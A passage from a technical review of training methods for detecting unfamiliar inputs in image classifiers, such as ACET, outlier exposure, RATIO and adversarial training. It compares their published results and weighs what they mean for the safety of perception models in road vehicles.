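Sampling more noise is an inefficient way to find such points. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) describes the corresponding problem for familiar images. It usually takes a lot of random noise to change a classifier's prediction, but for virtually any image a very small change in the right direction is enough. Such directions are easy to find with the network's gradients but very hard to find by chance.

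ACET therefore replaces the penalty at $z$ with the highest penalty anywhere in a small neighbourhood of $z$. The full objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{out}}(u)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum means that no pixel of the altered image $u$ may differ from the same pixel of $z$ by more than $\epsilon$. Nobody can solve this inner problem exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approximates it by projected gradient descent. One training step goes as follows:

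1. Draw equal numbers of labelled images and noise images.
2. For each noise image, compute whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the confidence, and move the pixel a small step in that direction.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forty times, and keep the version with the highest confidence.
4. Add the cross-entropy loss on the labelled images to the penalty on the altered noise images.
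5. Adjust the weights once to lower this sum.

After training, the search is no longer needed. The deployed model has the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

### The published settings

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 1 | Weight of the penalty. At 1, half of each batch is noise |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.3 | Size of the neighbourhood. Each pixel can move by 30% of its full range |
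| Search steps | 40 | How thoroughly training looks for the worst point |
| Step size | 0.0075 | How far a pixel moves in one step |

Forty steps of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, so a pixel can just reach the edge of its permitted range if every step goes the same way. The search accounts for most of the computation. Each noise image takes 40 passes through the network for the search and one more for the weight adjustment. Including the pass for the labelled image itself, this makes about 42 passes per labelled image, compared with one in ordinary training and two in CEDA.

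A neighbourhood of 0.3 is large enough to alter an image visibly. This is safe around noise, and the altered images that Hein and colleagues show have no recognisable content. It could be harmful around real photographs. If the neighbourhood of an unfamiliar photograph includes something that looks like a familiar object, the penalty lowers the model's confidence on that image while the cross-entropy loss raises it on similar ones. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used photographs as the unfamiliar images and reduced $\epsilon$ to 0.01, a hardly visible change, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles.

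They still ran into a related conflict, because their web photographs included pictures of the ten familiar classes even after they filtered out the CIFAR-10 images themselves. A team that took its unfamiliar images from unlabelled road recordings would have the same problem. Some of those frames would contain pedestrians, and the penalty would train the model to be less confident about pedestrians.

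### The original results

Hein and colleagues trained each model in three ways (plain, CEDA and ACET) on four standard datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The results date from 2018, and the networks were small by current standards.

| Test error | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
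| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

ACET hardly changed the test error. On MNIST the error rose from 0.51% to 0.66%, which is almost 30% in relative terms but only 15 more errors in 10,000 test images, and could be chance. The 43 fewer errors on CIFAR-10 could also be chance. On this evidence, ACET doesn't make predictions on familiar kinds of images noticeably worse, and there is no reason to think it makes them better.

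The next table gives FPR95 for the CIFAR-10 models (lower is better). For "adversarial noise", the testers started with noise images and searched for nearby images that made the model most confident. They used 200 search steps, five times as many as in training.

| Unfamiliar test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.783 | 0.146 | 0.118 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
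| Classroom photographs | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.678 |
| Noise | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.008 |

ACET reduced average confidence on adversarial noise as intended, from 1.000 to 0.112, close to the minimum of 0.1. With CEDA, it was still 0.985. House numbers also became much easier to reject, but neither method made a useful difference on the three sets of photographs. These results closely resemble those of the successful and weak confidence losses in the earlier worked example, except that here a single trained model produced both outcomes, depending on which unfamiliar images it received.

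CEDA, which trains on noise without any search, achieved about 96% of ACET's improvement on house numbers. The search added more for models trained on SVHN, whose FPR95 on classroom photographs was 0.324 with plain training, 0.084 with CEDA and 0.012 with ACET. On MNIST, the search wasn't needed even for adversarial noise, where CEDA had an FPR95 of 0.002 and ACET 0.042. The adversarial part of the loss mainly protects against inputs that a person or algorithm has chosen for their high confidence, and unfamiliar objects on a road are not usually chosen this way.

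ACET also lowered confidence on images altered to cause wrong answers, though its designers hadn't aimed for this. On altered CIFAR-10 test images, the plain model was fully confident on average, while the ACET model's average confidence was 0.633. That was still too high to be useful, because the AUROC for separating altered from ordinary images was 0.512, little better than guessing.

A later experiment casts some doubt on the result for house numbers. When Meinke and Hein trained a similar noise-based ACET model on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on house numbers was 0.828, compared with 0.981 in the original study. Their plain model reached 0.958, so ACET made the separation worse. Test error also rose, from 5.6% to 7.1%. The two training recipes were similar but not identical, and the effect of noise training on real images apparently depends heavily on implementation details.

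### Scaled inputs after ACET training

An ACET model is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on the ACET models and found that every model could still reach 99.9% confidence.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed, plain | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor needed, ACET | $3 \times 10^{15}$ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
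| Confidence above 95% after clipping, plain | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Confidence above 95% after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

ACET increased the factor needed to produce high confidence on three datasets and left it unchanged on CIFAR-100. The clipped results are more relevant for images, and ACET improved them on all four datasets. On SVHN, however, half of the clipped images still received high confidence. Multiplying random pixel values by 50 and then clipping them makes about 98% of them fully bright, so these images must have been almost entirely white, quite unlike the blurred noise used in training. Low confidence on one kind of meaningless image evidently doesn't guarantee low confidence on another. A camera pointed at the sun can produce a similar, nearly white image.

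### Generating the unfamiliar images

Noise is only one possible source of unfamiliar images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had already proposed a "confidence loss" that uses generated ones. Their penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's output,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(z)) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z)$$

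which is zero when all classes are equally probable and grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero.

They argued that unfamiliar training images should be close to the familiar ones. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, they scattered 100 unfamiliar points over a large square, and the classifier remained overconfident near the labelled data. When they scattered the same number over a smaller square around the labelled data, the classifier was confident only where it had labelled examples. Covering the large square would have taken many more points, and the space of possible images is much larger than that square.

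Lee and colleagues generated such images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. The generator normally learns to imitate the training data. They added the penalty to its objective so that it also learns to produce images the classifier is unsure about. Together, the two aims push the generated images towards the edge of the familiar distribution. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to give low confidence to the generated images.

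"Adversarial" therefore means something different here than in ACET, which searches for images on which the classifier is too confident. This generator looks for images that are near the data and on which the classifier is not confident. Du Mas des Bourboux (2022), in *TrustGAN*, later reversed the generator's aim, training it to produce varied attacks that make the classifier confident. That is closer to ACET, with a trained network in place of the gradient search. In one example, an ordinary digit classifier labels a picture of a pangolin as a 5 with 81% confidence. After TrustGAN training, the confidence is 0.4%, on a scale where zero means a random guess. He tested the method only on digits and radio signals.

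With the GAN, the FPR95 on scene photographs fell from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 53.7% to 1.1% for a house-number classifier. These figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. The developer of a road vehicle could not tune settings this way, because they have no sample of the unfamiliar objects the vehicle will meet.

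In an experiment without the GAN, they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the only unfamiliar images. The classifier learned to recognise house numbers rather than unfamiliar images in general: FPR95 fell from 86.3% to 0.2% on house numbers but rose from 86.0% to 89.5% on scene photographs.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a model for low confidence on a large, varied set of real unfamiliar images, without searching for the worst case around them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, at about the same time as ACET. For classifiers, the penalty is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's output. This penalty differs from the divergence used by Lee and colleagues only by the constant $\log K$, so the two have the same effect on the weights.

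For the CIFAR classifiers, the unfamiliar images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and applied the penalty for ten extra rounds after ordinary training. They defined FPR95 as the share of familiar images flagged by mistake. This share fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets that the models had not seen in training. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for ACET because the definitions of FPR95 differ.

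The variety of outlier images mattered more than their number. A subset of 50,000 web pictures worked almost as well as the full collection. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved markedly as the number of outlier classes rose from ten to thirty, and very little after that. Familiar images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

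Hendrycks and colleagues also reran the GAN method with its default settings, without tuning it for each test set. On CIFAR-10, it raised the false alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%, though AUROC improved slightly. Adding outlier exposure to the same network reduced the rate to 11.8%. Real images worked better than generated ones as unfamiliar examples and were much simpler to obtain.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods using the same web images for each, which separates the effect of the images from the effect of the search. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100, where noise-based ACET had made no difference.

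| Training | Test error | AUROC | AUROC after a search within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.9% | 0.843 | 0.130 |
| Outlier exposure | 9.3% | 0.924 | 0.110 |
| CEDA with web pictures | 11.4% | 0.918 | 0.319 |
| ACET with web pictures | 10.7% | 0.907 | 0.745 |

Replacing noise with real pictures improved results on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, which the search had not done. The search made the model far more resistant to deliberate changes but slightly worse on unaltered images. A team worried about unusual objects rather than attackers should probably collect varied unfamiliar images before adding the search.

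The figures in the last column depend on how well the attack worked, because its search can miss points of high confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore proposed GOOD, a training method that computes an upper limit on the confidence throughout the neighbourhood and lowers that limit. It computes the limit by passing a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer. The version they recommend for CIFAR-10 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.423 on CIFAR-100 images under any change within 0.01. That is a weak guarantee, but ACET gives none. GOOD's AUROC on unaltered images was 0.856, well below that of outlier exposure.

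### RATIO and the cost of combining methods

Adversarial training and ACET use the same kind of search around different images. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined them in a method called RATIO. Around each familiar image, the algorithm searches for the change that most increases the loss on the correct label. Around each unfamiliar image, it searches for the change that moves the output furthest from uniform:

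$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|u-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} -\log p_y(u)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_2 \le \epsilon_o} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The distance is Euclidean over all pixels, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a small change to many.

They replaced ACET's original penalty, the log-confidence, with the uniform target of outlier exposure because they found the log-confidence harder to optimise. The reason may be its small gradient at high confidence. The slope of the log-confidence with respect to the leading class's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the confidence. At $p = 0.999$ the slope is only 0.001, so the images that most need correcting have almost no effect on the weight updates. For the uniform target with ten classes, the slope at the same confidence is 0.899.

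Even with the new penalty, Augustin and colleagues describe ACET as difficult to train. On CIFAR-10 it failed with their standard 50-layer network, and they had to use one with 18 layers. On CIFAR-100 it failed with the smaller network too, and they left it out of the comparison. The trouble seemed to be that the search stopped working at some point during training. RATIO trained without such problems. Their CIFAR-10 results were:

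| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET (18 layers) | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |

RATIO has the best figures in both columns that show results under attack. Adversarial training alone separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones slightly less well than plain training does, so robustness on familiar images does not replace a confidence loss. ACET, which never trains on altered familiar images, still classifies about half of them correctly.

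RATIO gives up accuracy on ordinary images to achieve this. Its error rate is 6.5%, compared with 3.8% for plain training, so it makes roughly 70% more mistakes on familiar inputs. Whether RATIO reduces silent failures overall depends on how many of the extra mistakes have low confidence and how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Outlier exposure had the highest accuracy and the best AUROC on unaltered images, and it needs no search for adversarial inputs. It is the natural baseline for any adversarial confidence loss when a perception model faces rare objects more often than deliberate attacks.

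## Where the benefit of a confidence loss stops

Noise-based ACET made house numbers easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier to reject, but made almost no difference on photographs of other things. Unfamiliar objects on a road resemble those photographs more than noise. A camera also captures familiar objects through fog and rain, and a few people may try to fool the model on purpose. A confidence loss helps much less under these conditions.

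### Near unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training rewards only features that help a classifier tell its classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes a model trained to distinguish cars from trucks. If a picture of a dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars, the model may confidently call the dog a truck, because its training never rewarded features that separate vehicles from animals.

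A network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested on dogs reproduced the problem. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with its features for cats. A detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data had an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. To identify cats, the network only needed features that distinguish them from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs have most of those features too.

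A further weakness of softmax confidence is that it measures how strongly the model favours one known class over the others, even when the input belongs to none of them. Confidence can therefore be low for a familiar input, such as a blurred photograph of a familiar animal that fits two classes equally well, and high for an unfamiliar one, as in the truck example.

Noise is a poor substitute for unusual objects, probably because a network can avoid the penalty by learning to recognise noise itself. It could do this by detecting the lack of clear edges and surfaces, for instance, and then giving every class the same score. A photograph of a deer has edges and surfaces, so what the network learned about noise doesn't lower its confidence on the deer. ACET's search doesn't help, because the altered images it finds are still noise.

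Larger models have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues took the features of four ImageNet models and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the classifier could not cleanly separate the hardest unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that conclusion is too strong for a confidence loss. A more flexible classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses, and the four models had not been trained with outlier exposure, which changes the features themselves.

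Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which, for each unfamiliar dataset, they kept only the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting it. The AUROC of distance-based detection rose by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one dataset made detection of others worse. Training on one kind of outlier could also make a model worse at detecting other kinds. Lee and colleagues' classifier, trained to reject house numbers, became slightly worse at rejecting scene photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure doesn't fix the underlying mismatch. It can still help when the outliers resemble the images the model will be given, as the results with web pictures showed, but a developer has to obtain suitable images.

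### Generated examples near the boundary

If suitable images are hard to collect, a developer can try to generate them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with SynOOD, which turns familiar photographs into similar-looking pictures of something else:

1. A language model that accepts images lists what a photograph contains apart from its main object. For a picture of a panda, the list might include bamboo, a leaf and a railing.
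2. An image generator repaints the photograph with these words as prompts. The panda gradually gives way to background elements, while the style and setting stay the same.
3. An ordinary image classifier scores how unfamiliar the result looks, and the gradient of this score adjusts the random noise from which the generator starts. The process runs for three rounds.

SynOOD builds on CLIP, a model that can compare an image with any written label. An existing method called NegLabel gives CLIP thousands of "negative labels", words for things outside the known classes. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of known labels and $\mathcal{Y}^-$ the set of negative ones, an image $x$ gets the score

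$$S(x) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y})}{\mathrm{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y}) + \mathrm{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y}^-)}$$

where sim is the total similarity between the image and the labels in a set. SynOOD assigns each generated image to a negative label and trains a small part of the system to match the two. This is not strictly a confidence loss, because the target is a label for something else and not equal probability for every class. It does test the idea that unfamiliar training images should lie close to the familiar ones.

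| Method | Near inputs, AUROC | Near inputs, FPR95 | Far inputs, AUROC | Far inputs, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 0.755 | 74.7% | 0.943 | 25.7% |
| SynOOD | 0.776 | 71.7% | 0.962 | 17.1% |
| Best classifier trained on all of ImageNet | 0.822 | not given | 0.961 | not given |

SynOOD was designed for near inputs, but it accepts only 4% fewer of them than NegLabel, compared with a third fewer far inputs. That 4% is a drop of three percentage points, and SynOOD still accepts more than 70% of near inputs. The weak confidence loss in the earlier worked example produced an improvement of about the same size, and it removed about 1% of silent failures.

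The repainting did help. In a separate test on four unfamiliar datasets, two of which are also among the far inputs in the table, training on repainted photographs lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 14.3%. Training on pictures generated directly from the negative labels lowered it only to 21.9%. But adding more than 50,000 generated images made the result slightly worse.

The last row of the table shows a classifier trained with varied image distortions and combined with a run-time detection score. It was trained on more than 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, while SynOOD used 50,000. Li and colleagues attribute the classifier's better result on near inputs to this difference. If they are right, more labelled data from the known classes may improve detection of near inputs more than better artificial outliers would.

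### Known objects in new conditions

Li and colleagues criticize much of the research on detection methods for trying to detect inputs with a covariate shift, such as fog, when models should learn to handle them.

A confidence loss may make familiar objects harder to handle in poor conditions. The outlier images used in training differ from the other training data in their objects, but often also in sharpness, lighting and camera. The network can reduce the penalty by responding to any of these differences. If it learns to associate poor contrast with unfamiliar images, it will become less confident about pedestrians in fog. It would then detect new classes better on a benchmark whose familiar images are all clear, but the car would brake or hand over control more often in bad weather.

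A team can check for this by training the same network with and without the confidence loss and testing both versions on known objects in fog, at night and through another camera. It should report accuracy and the share of correct outputs that fall below the confidence threshold, separately from the results on new classes. A single AUROC that counts foggy pedestrians as unfamiliar inputs would rise when the model rejects them.

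Adversarial training can cause a large drop in accuracy that a team would underestimate if it tested only under familiar conditions. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, retrained models that find a vehicle's location by matching its camera image to a database of street photographs. The models became more resistant to manipulated images, but on two benchmarks with strong distribution shift they lost up to 24 percentage points of accuracy on unmanipulated images. One of these benchmarks, Nordland, compares views of the same railway line in different seasons. The training method is not a confidence loss, so the 24-point figure doesn't apply to confidence losses.

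### The rest of the training recipe

Developers also change their training recipes for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar inputs, usually to gain accuracy. Many researchers have assumed that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this assumption on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipes. Some recipes used heavily altered images, while others used adversarial training, longer schedules or an initial training stage without labels. Krumpl and colleagues combined each classifier with 21 detectors, each of which computes a score from an already trained model. They used eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

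Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the standard model's accuracy, then fell slightly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The decline is too weak to predict how any single model will do, but it contradicts the idea that higher accuracy automatically improves detection. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images and their labels. These recipes narrow the range of the largest class scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

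Most of the adversarially trained models had low accuracy, and detection was generally worse in that range than at the standard model's accuracy. Adversarial training reduces accuracy and also shrinks the gaps between class scores, which many detectors depend on. Similarly, in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, adversarial training alone gave a slightly lower AUROC than plain training.

No detector was best for every model. The particular combination of classifier and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but it did very well with some training recipes and only moderately with others. Several detectors performed at or near their best on the standard model, which their developers had probably used to test them.

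None of the 56 models was trained with a confidence loss, so the study doesn't measure the effect of one. But a confidence loss changes the class scores, so a detector chosen for the old model may no longer be the best choice for the new one. If a team also changes its image augmentation in the same experiment, it can't tell which change produced the result.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well three scores separate correct from wrong predictions on familiar images. The table gives AUROC values across the 56 models.

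| Score | Correct against wrong, both familiar | Correct familiar against unfamiliar | Wrong familiar against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Distance to nearest training examples (KNN) | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| Statistics from all layers (GRAM) | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM has a serious weakness as a fallback trigger because it is no better than chance at finding the model's own mistakes. It looks ideal for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since it works equally well whether or not the model has classified the familiar image correctly. Softmax confidence often confuses wrong predictions with unfamiliar inputs, but this does no harm in a fallback, which should reject both. The silent failure rate $S(t)$ counts both kinds of error, and softmax confidence may well be the better choice by that measure.

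### Deliberate attacks on the detector

An attacker can defeat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in two ways. They can alter an unfamiliar image to raise its score, so that the system accepts it and fails silently. They can also lower the score of a familiar image, which triggers a needless fallback that could stop a car in traffic.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested attacks in both directions on CIFAR-10 models with no special training. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. When the attack raised the scores of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.038, so an altered unfamiliar image almost always received a higher confidence score than a familiar one.

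Their defence, ROSS, works on a model that has already been trained. It makes 25 copies of the input with different random noise, scores each copy and takes the median, which a few extreme scores barely affect. It gives a bonus to inputs with a high median and little variation between copies, because the scores of unfamiliar inputs tend to vary more. The amount of noise determines how much the defence reduces ordinary performance. The table shows AUROC for GEN, a score based on the spread of the softmax values.

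| Noise added to each copy | No attack | Attack of up to 2 steps | Attack of up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 (chosen setting) | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.505 |

ROSS is useful mainly against small changes. Under the stronger attack, the chosen setting raises AUROC from 0.035 for the undefended score to 0.543, which is still close to guessing, and 88% of unfamiliar inputs pass at the FPR95 threshold.

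A defence can also work against attacks that push scores in one direction but not the other. PRO, an earlier method, looks for nearby points where the model is less confident. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and changes of up to 4 steps, it raised one detector's AUROC from 0.329 to 0.388 under attacks that lower scores, but reduced it from 0.304 to 0.284 under attacks that raise them. A published figure for "robust detection" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which images the attacker could alter and whether the attack raised or lowered their scores.

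Training against attacks appears to achieve much more. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) trains a network called SaGD on altered familiar images and arranges its features so that each class forms a compact cluster. SaGD scores an input by its distance to the nearby training examples. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its FPR95 was 22.5% without an attack and averaged 27.7% across that condition and five different attacks. ATD, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, averaged 42.6%.

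Li and colleagues report that ACET and CCU, Meinke and Hein's method that uses density models, averaged above 60% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100. ACET did better in earlier tests that altered only the unfamiliar images. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacker could alter familiar images too, and nothing in ACET's training keeps confidence high on those.

SaGD's performance also depended heavily on the attack used in training. A version trained on images from PGD, the standard step-by-step gradient attack, had an FPR95 of 20% under one test attack but 87% on unaltered images. Only the version trained on the Jitter attack did well in all six conditions.

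### Attackers who know the defence

On CIFAR-100, SaGD's FPR95 was 50.9% without an attack and 48.3% under PGD. The attack made detection slightly easier, so it can't be a strong test of the defence. The likely reason is that PGD and the other attacks in the comparison were designed to change a classifier's predictions, whereas SaGD scores inputs by distance. Li and colleagues added AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, and FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose only to 32.2%, but AutoAttack was also designed for classifiers. An attacker who knew about SaGD would look for changes that reduce the distance itself, and these figures don't show how well SaGD would perform against such an attack.

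*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction when testing a detector that finds cars in aerial images. The attacker prints a patterned patch and fixes it to a car's roof so that the detector misses the car. In the "transfer" test, the attacker designs the patch on a publicly available model and knows nothing about the defence. In the "defence-aware" test, the attacker uses the defended model's weights to optimise the patch. Wang and colleagues consider the transfer attack more practical and use the defence-aware attack to look for weaknesses.

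A safety case needs the result from the defence-aware attack, because a developer can't assume that a defence will stay secret, and one successful patch can be printed many times. Defences often work by disrupting the signal that a standard attack follows, and they fail once an attacker accounts for them. Wang and colleagues cite several image-processing defences, including JPEG compression, that other researchers broke this way.

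Stoica and colleagues tried an attack that accounts for ROSS's random noise by averaging over noisy copies. It was weaker than the ordinary attack on the underlying score, leaving AUROC about three points higher. This is better evidence of robustness than a test that ignores the defence, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training runs the same kind of search as ACET, but around familiar images and with the correct label as the target. Its objective is

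$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|u-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(u;\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum finds the altered image $u$ on which the loss is highest, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the model gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.94, the ordinary loss is 0.06. If the search finds an altered version with a probability of 0.05, the loss there is 3.0, and training corrects the model as though it had missed the pedestrian.

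| Method | Images that training alters | Output that training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | Equal probabilities on unfamiliar images |
| ACET | Unfamiliar images | Equal probabilities |
| Adversarial training | Familiar images | The correct label |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | Familiar images | Less confidence as the alteration grows |

Adversarial training can correct some wrong predictions on manipulated images, which a confidence loss isn't designed to do. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Papers on robust models rarely report the size of this drop, because they compare each new model with earlier robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured it by comparing 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

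| Images and permitted change | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy, under attack | Mean loss on unaltered images | Mean loss, exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
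| ImageNet, 4 steps per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

On ImageNet, the average robust model is 8.5 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, getting about 269 of every 1,000 ordinary images wrong instead of 184. It still gets more than half of the attacked images wrong.

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because all 30 robust models are compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. For about half of all the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model with the same architecture and used a related one. On CIFAR-100, these substitutes make the accuracy loss look larger than the exact matches do. Other choices probably make it look smaller, since about a quarter of the robust models in the larger CIFAR-10 group had extra training data, and the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with older recipes that have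 since been improved.

In the earlier worked example, the classifier misclassified 245 of 9,800 familiar inputs, and 60% of those errors passed the confidence threshold. If adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, the smallest average drop in the table, errors on familiar inputs would rise to 588. At the same 60% rate, about 353 of them would pass the threshold, which is more than the original total of 287 silent failures on familiar and unfamiliar inputs combined. The real increase could be smaller, because adversarially trained models tend to have smaller gaps between class scores, so a lower share of their errors might pass. The developer would have to measure that share before claiming any benefit on roads where nobody manipulates the images.

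### Reducing the accuracy loss

The accuracy loss has become smaller over time. Bunzel found that the mean accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Some of the gain comes from better architectures, which have improved ordinary models too. Only one of the 30 robust ImageNet models was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points.

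Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, suggest that adversarial training gains little from altering images already close to a decision boundary. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, they picked out the correctly classified images whose predicted label an attack could change with less than a tenth of the usual alteration. Reducing the alterations to these images during training hardly affected the model's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing the alterations to the other images made the model much less robust.

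Wang and colleagues' method, RAAT, therefore applies a smaller, fixed alteration to images near a boundary and adds a term that makes the network's output change gradually between altered versions of the same image. They report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are all collections of small images, so its value for road scenes is unknown.

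Kira and colleagues took a different approach with their place recognition models. Before running any experiments, they decided that a retrained model could lose at most five points of accuracy on ordinary validation images. They then added a term that keeps the network's description of an altered image close to the original model's description of the unaltered one:

$$\lambda\,\|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

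The released models used as starting points almost never found the right place when an attacker changed the colour values of the camera image by a single step. Standard adversarial training produced no usable model within the five-point limit on lost ordinary accuracy. The new method raised accuracy under attack, averaged over changes of 2 and 4 steps, from zero to 47.3% for one architecture and 55.3% for another. Standard adversarial training could exceed these figures, but only by losing about three times as much ordinary accuracy.

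Setting the limit in advance is useful for any of these methods because it prevents a team from choosing the most flattering compromise afterwards. However, a limit met on the validation images may not hold on other images. The 24-point drops on Nordland and a second benchmark came from this project, so the validation images need to include the bad weather and unusual lighting in the operational design domain (ODD).

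### Lowering confidence on altered familiar images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training combines ideas from both families. It searches around familiar images, as adversarial training does, but teaches the model to become less confident as the alteration grows. For an altered image, the target probability of class $k$ is

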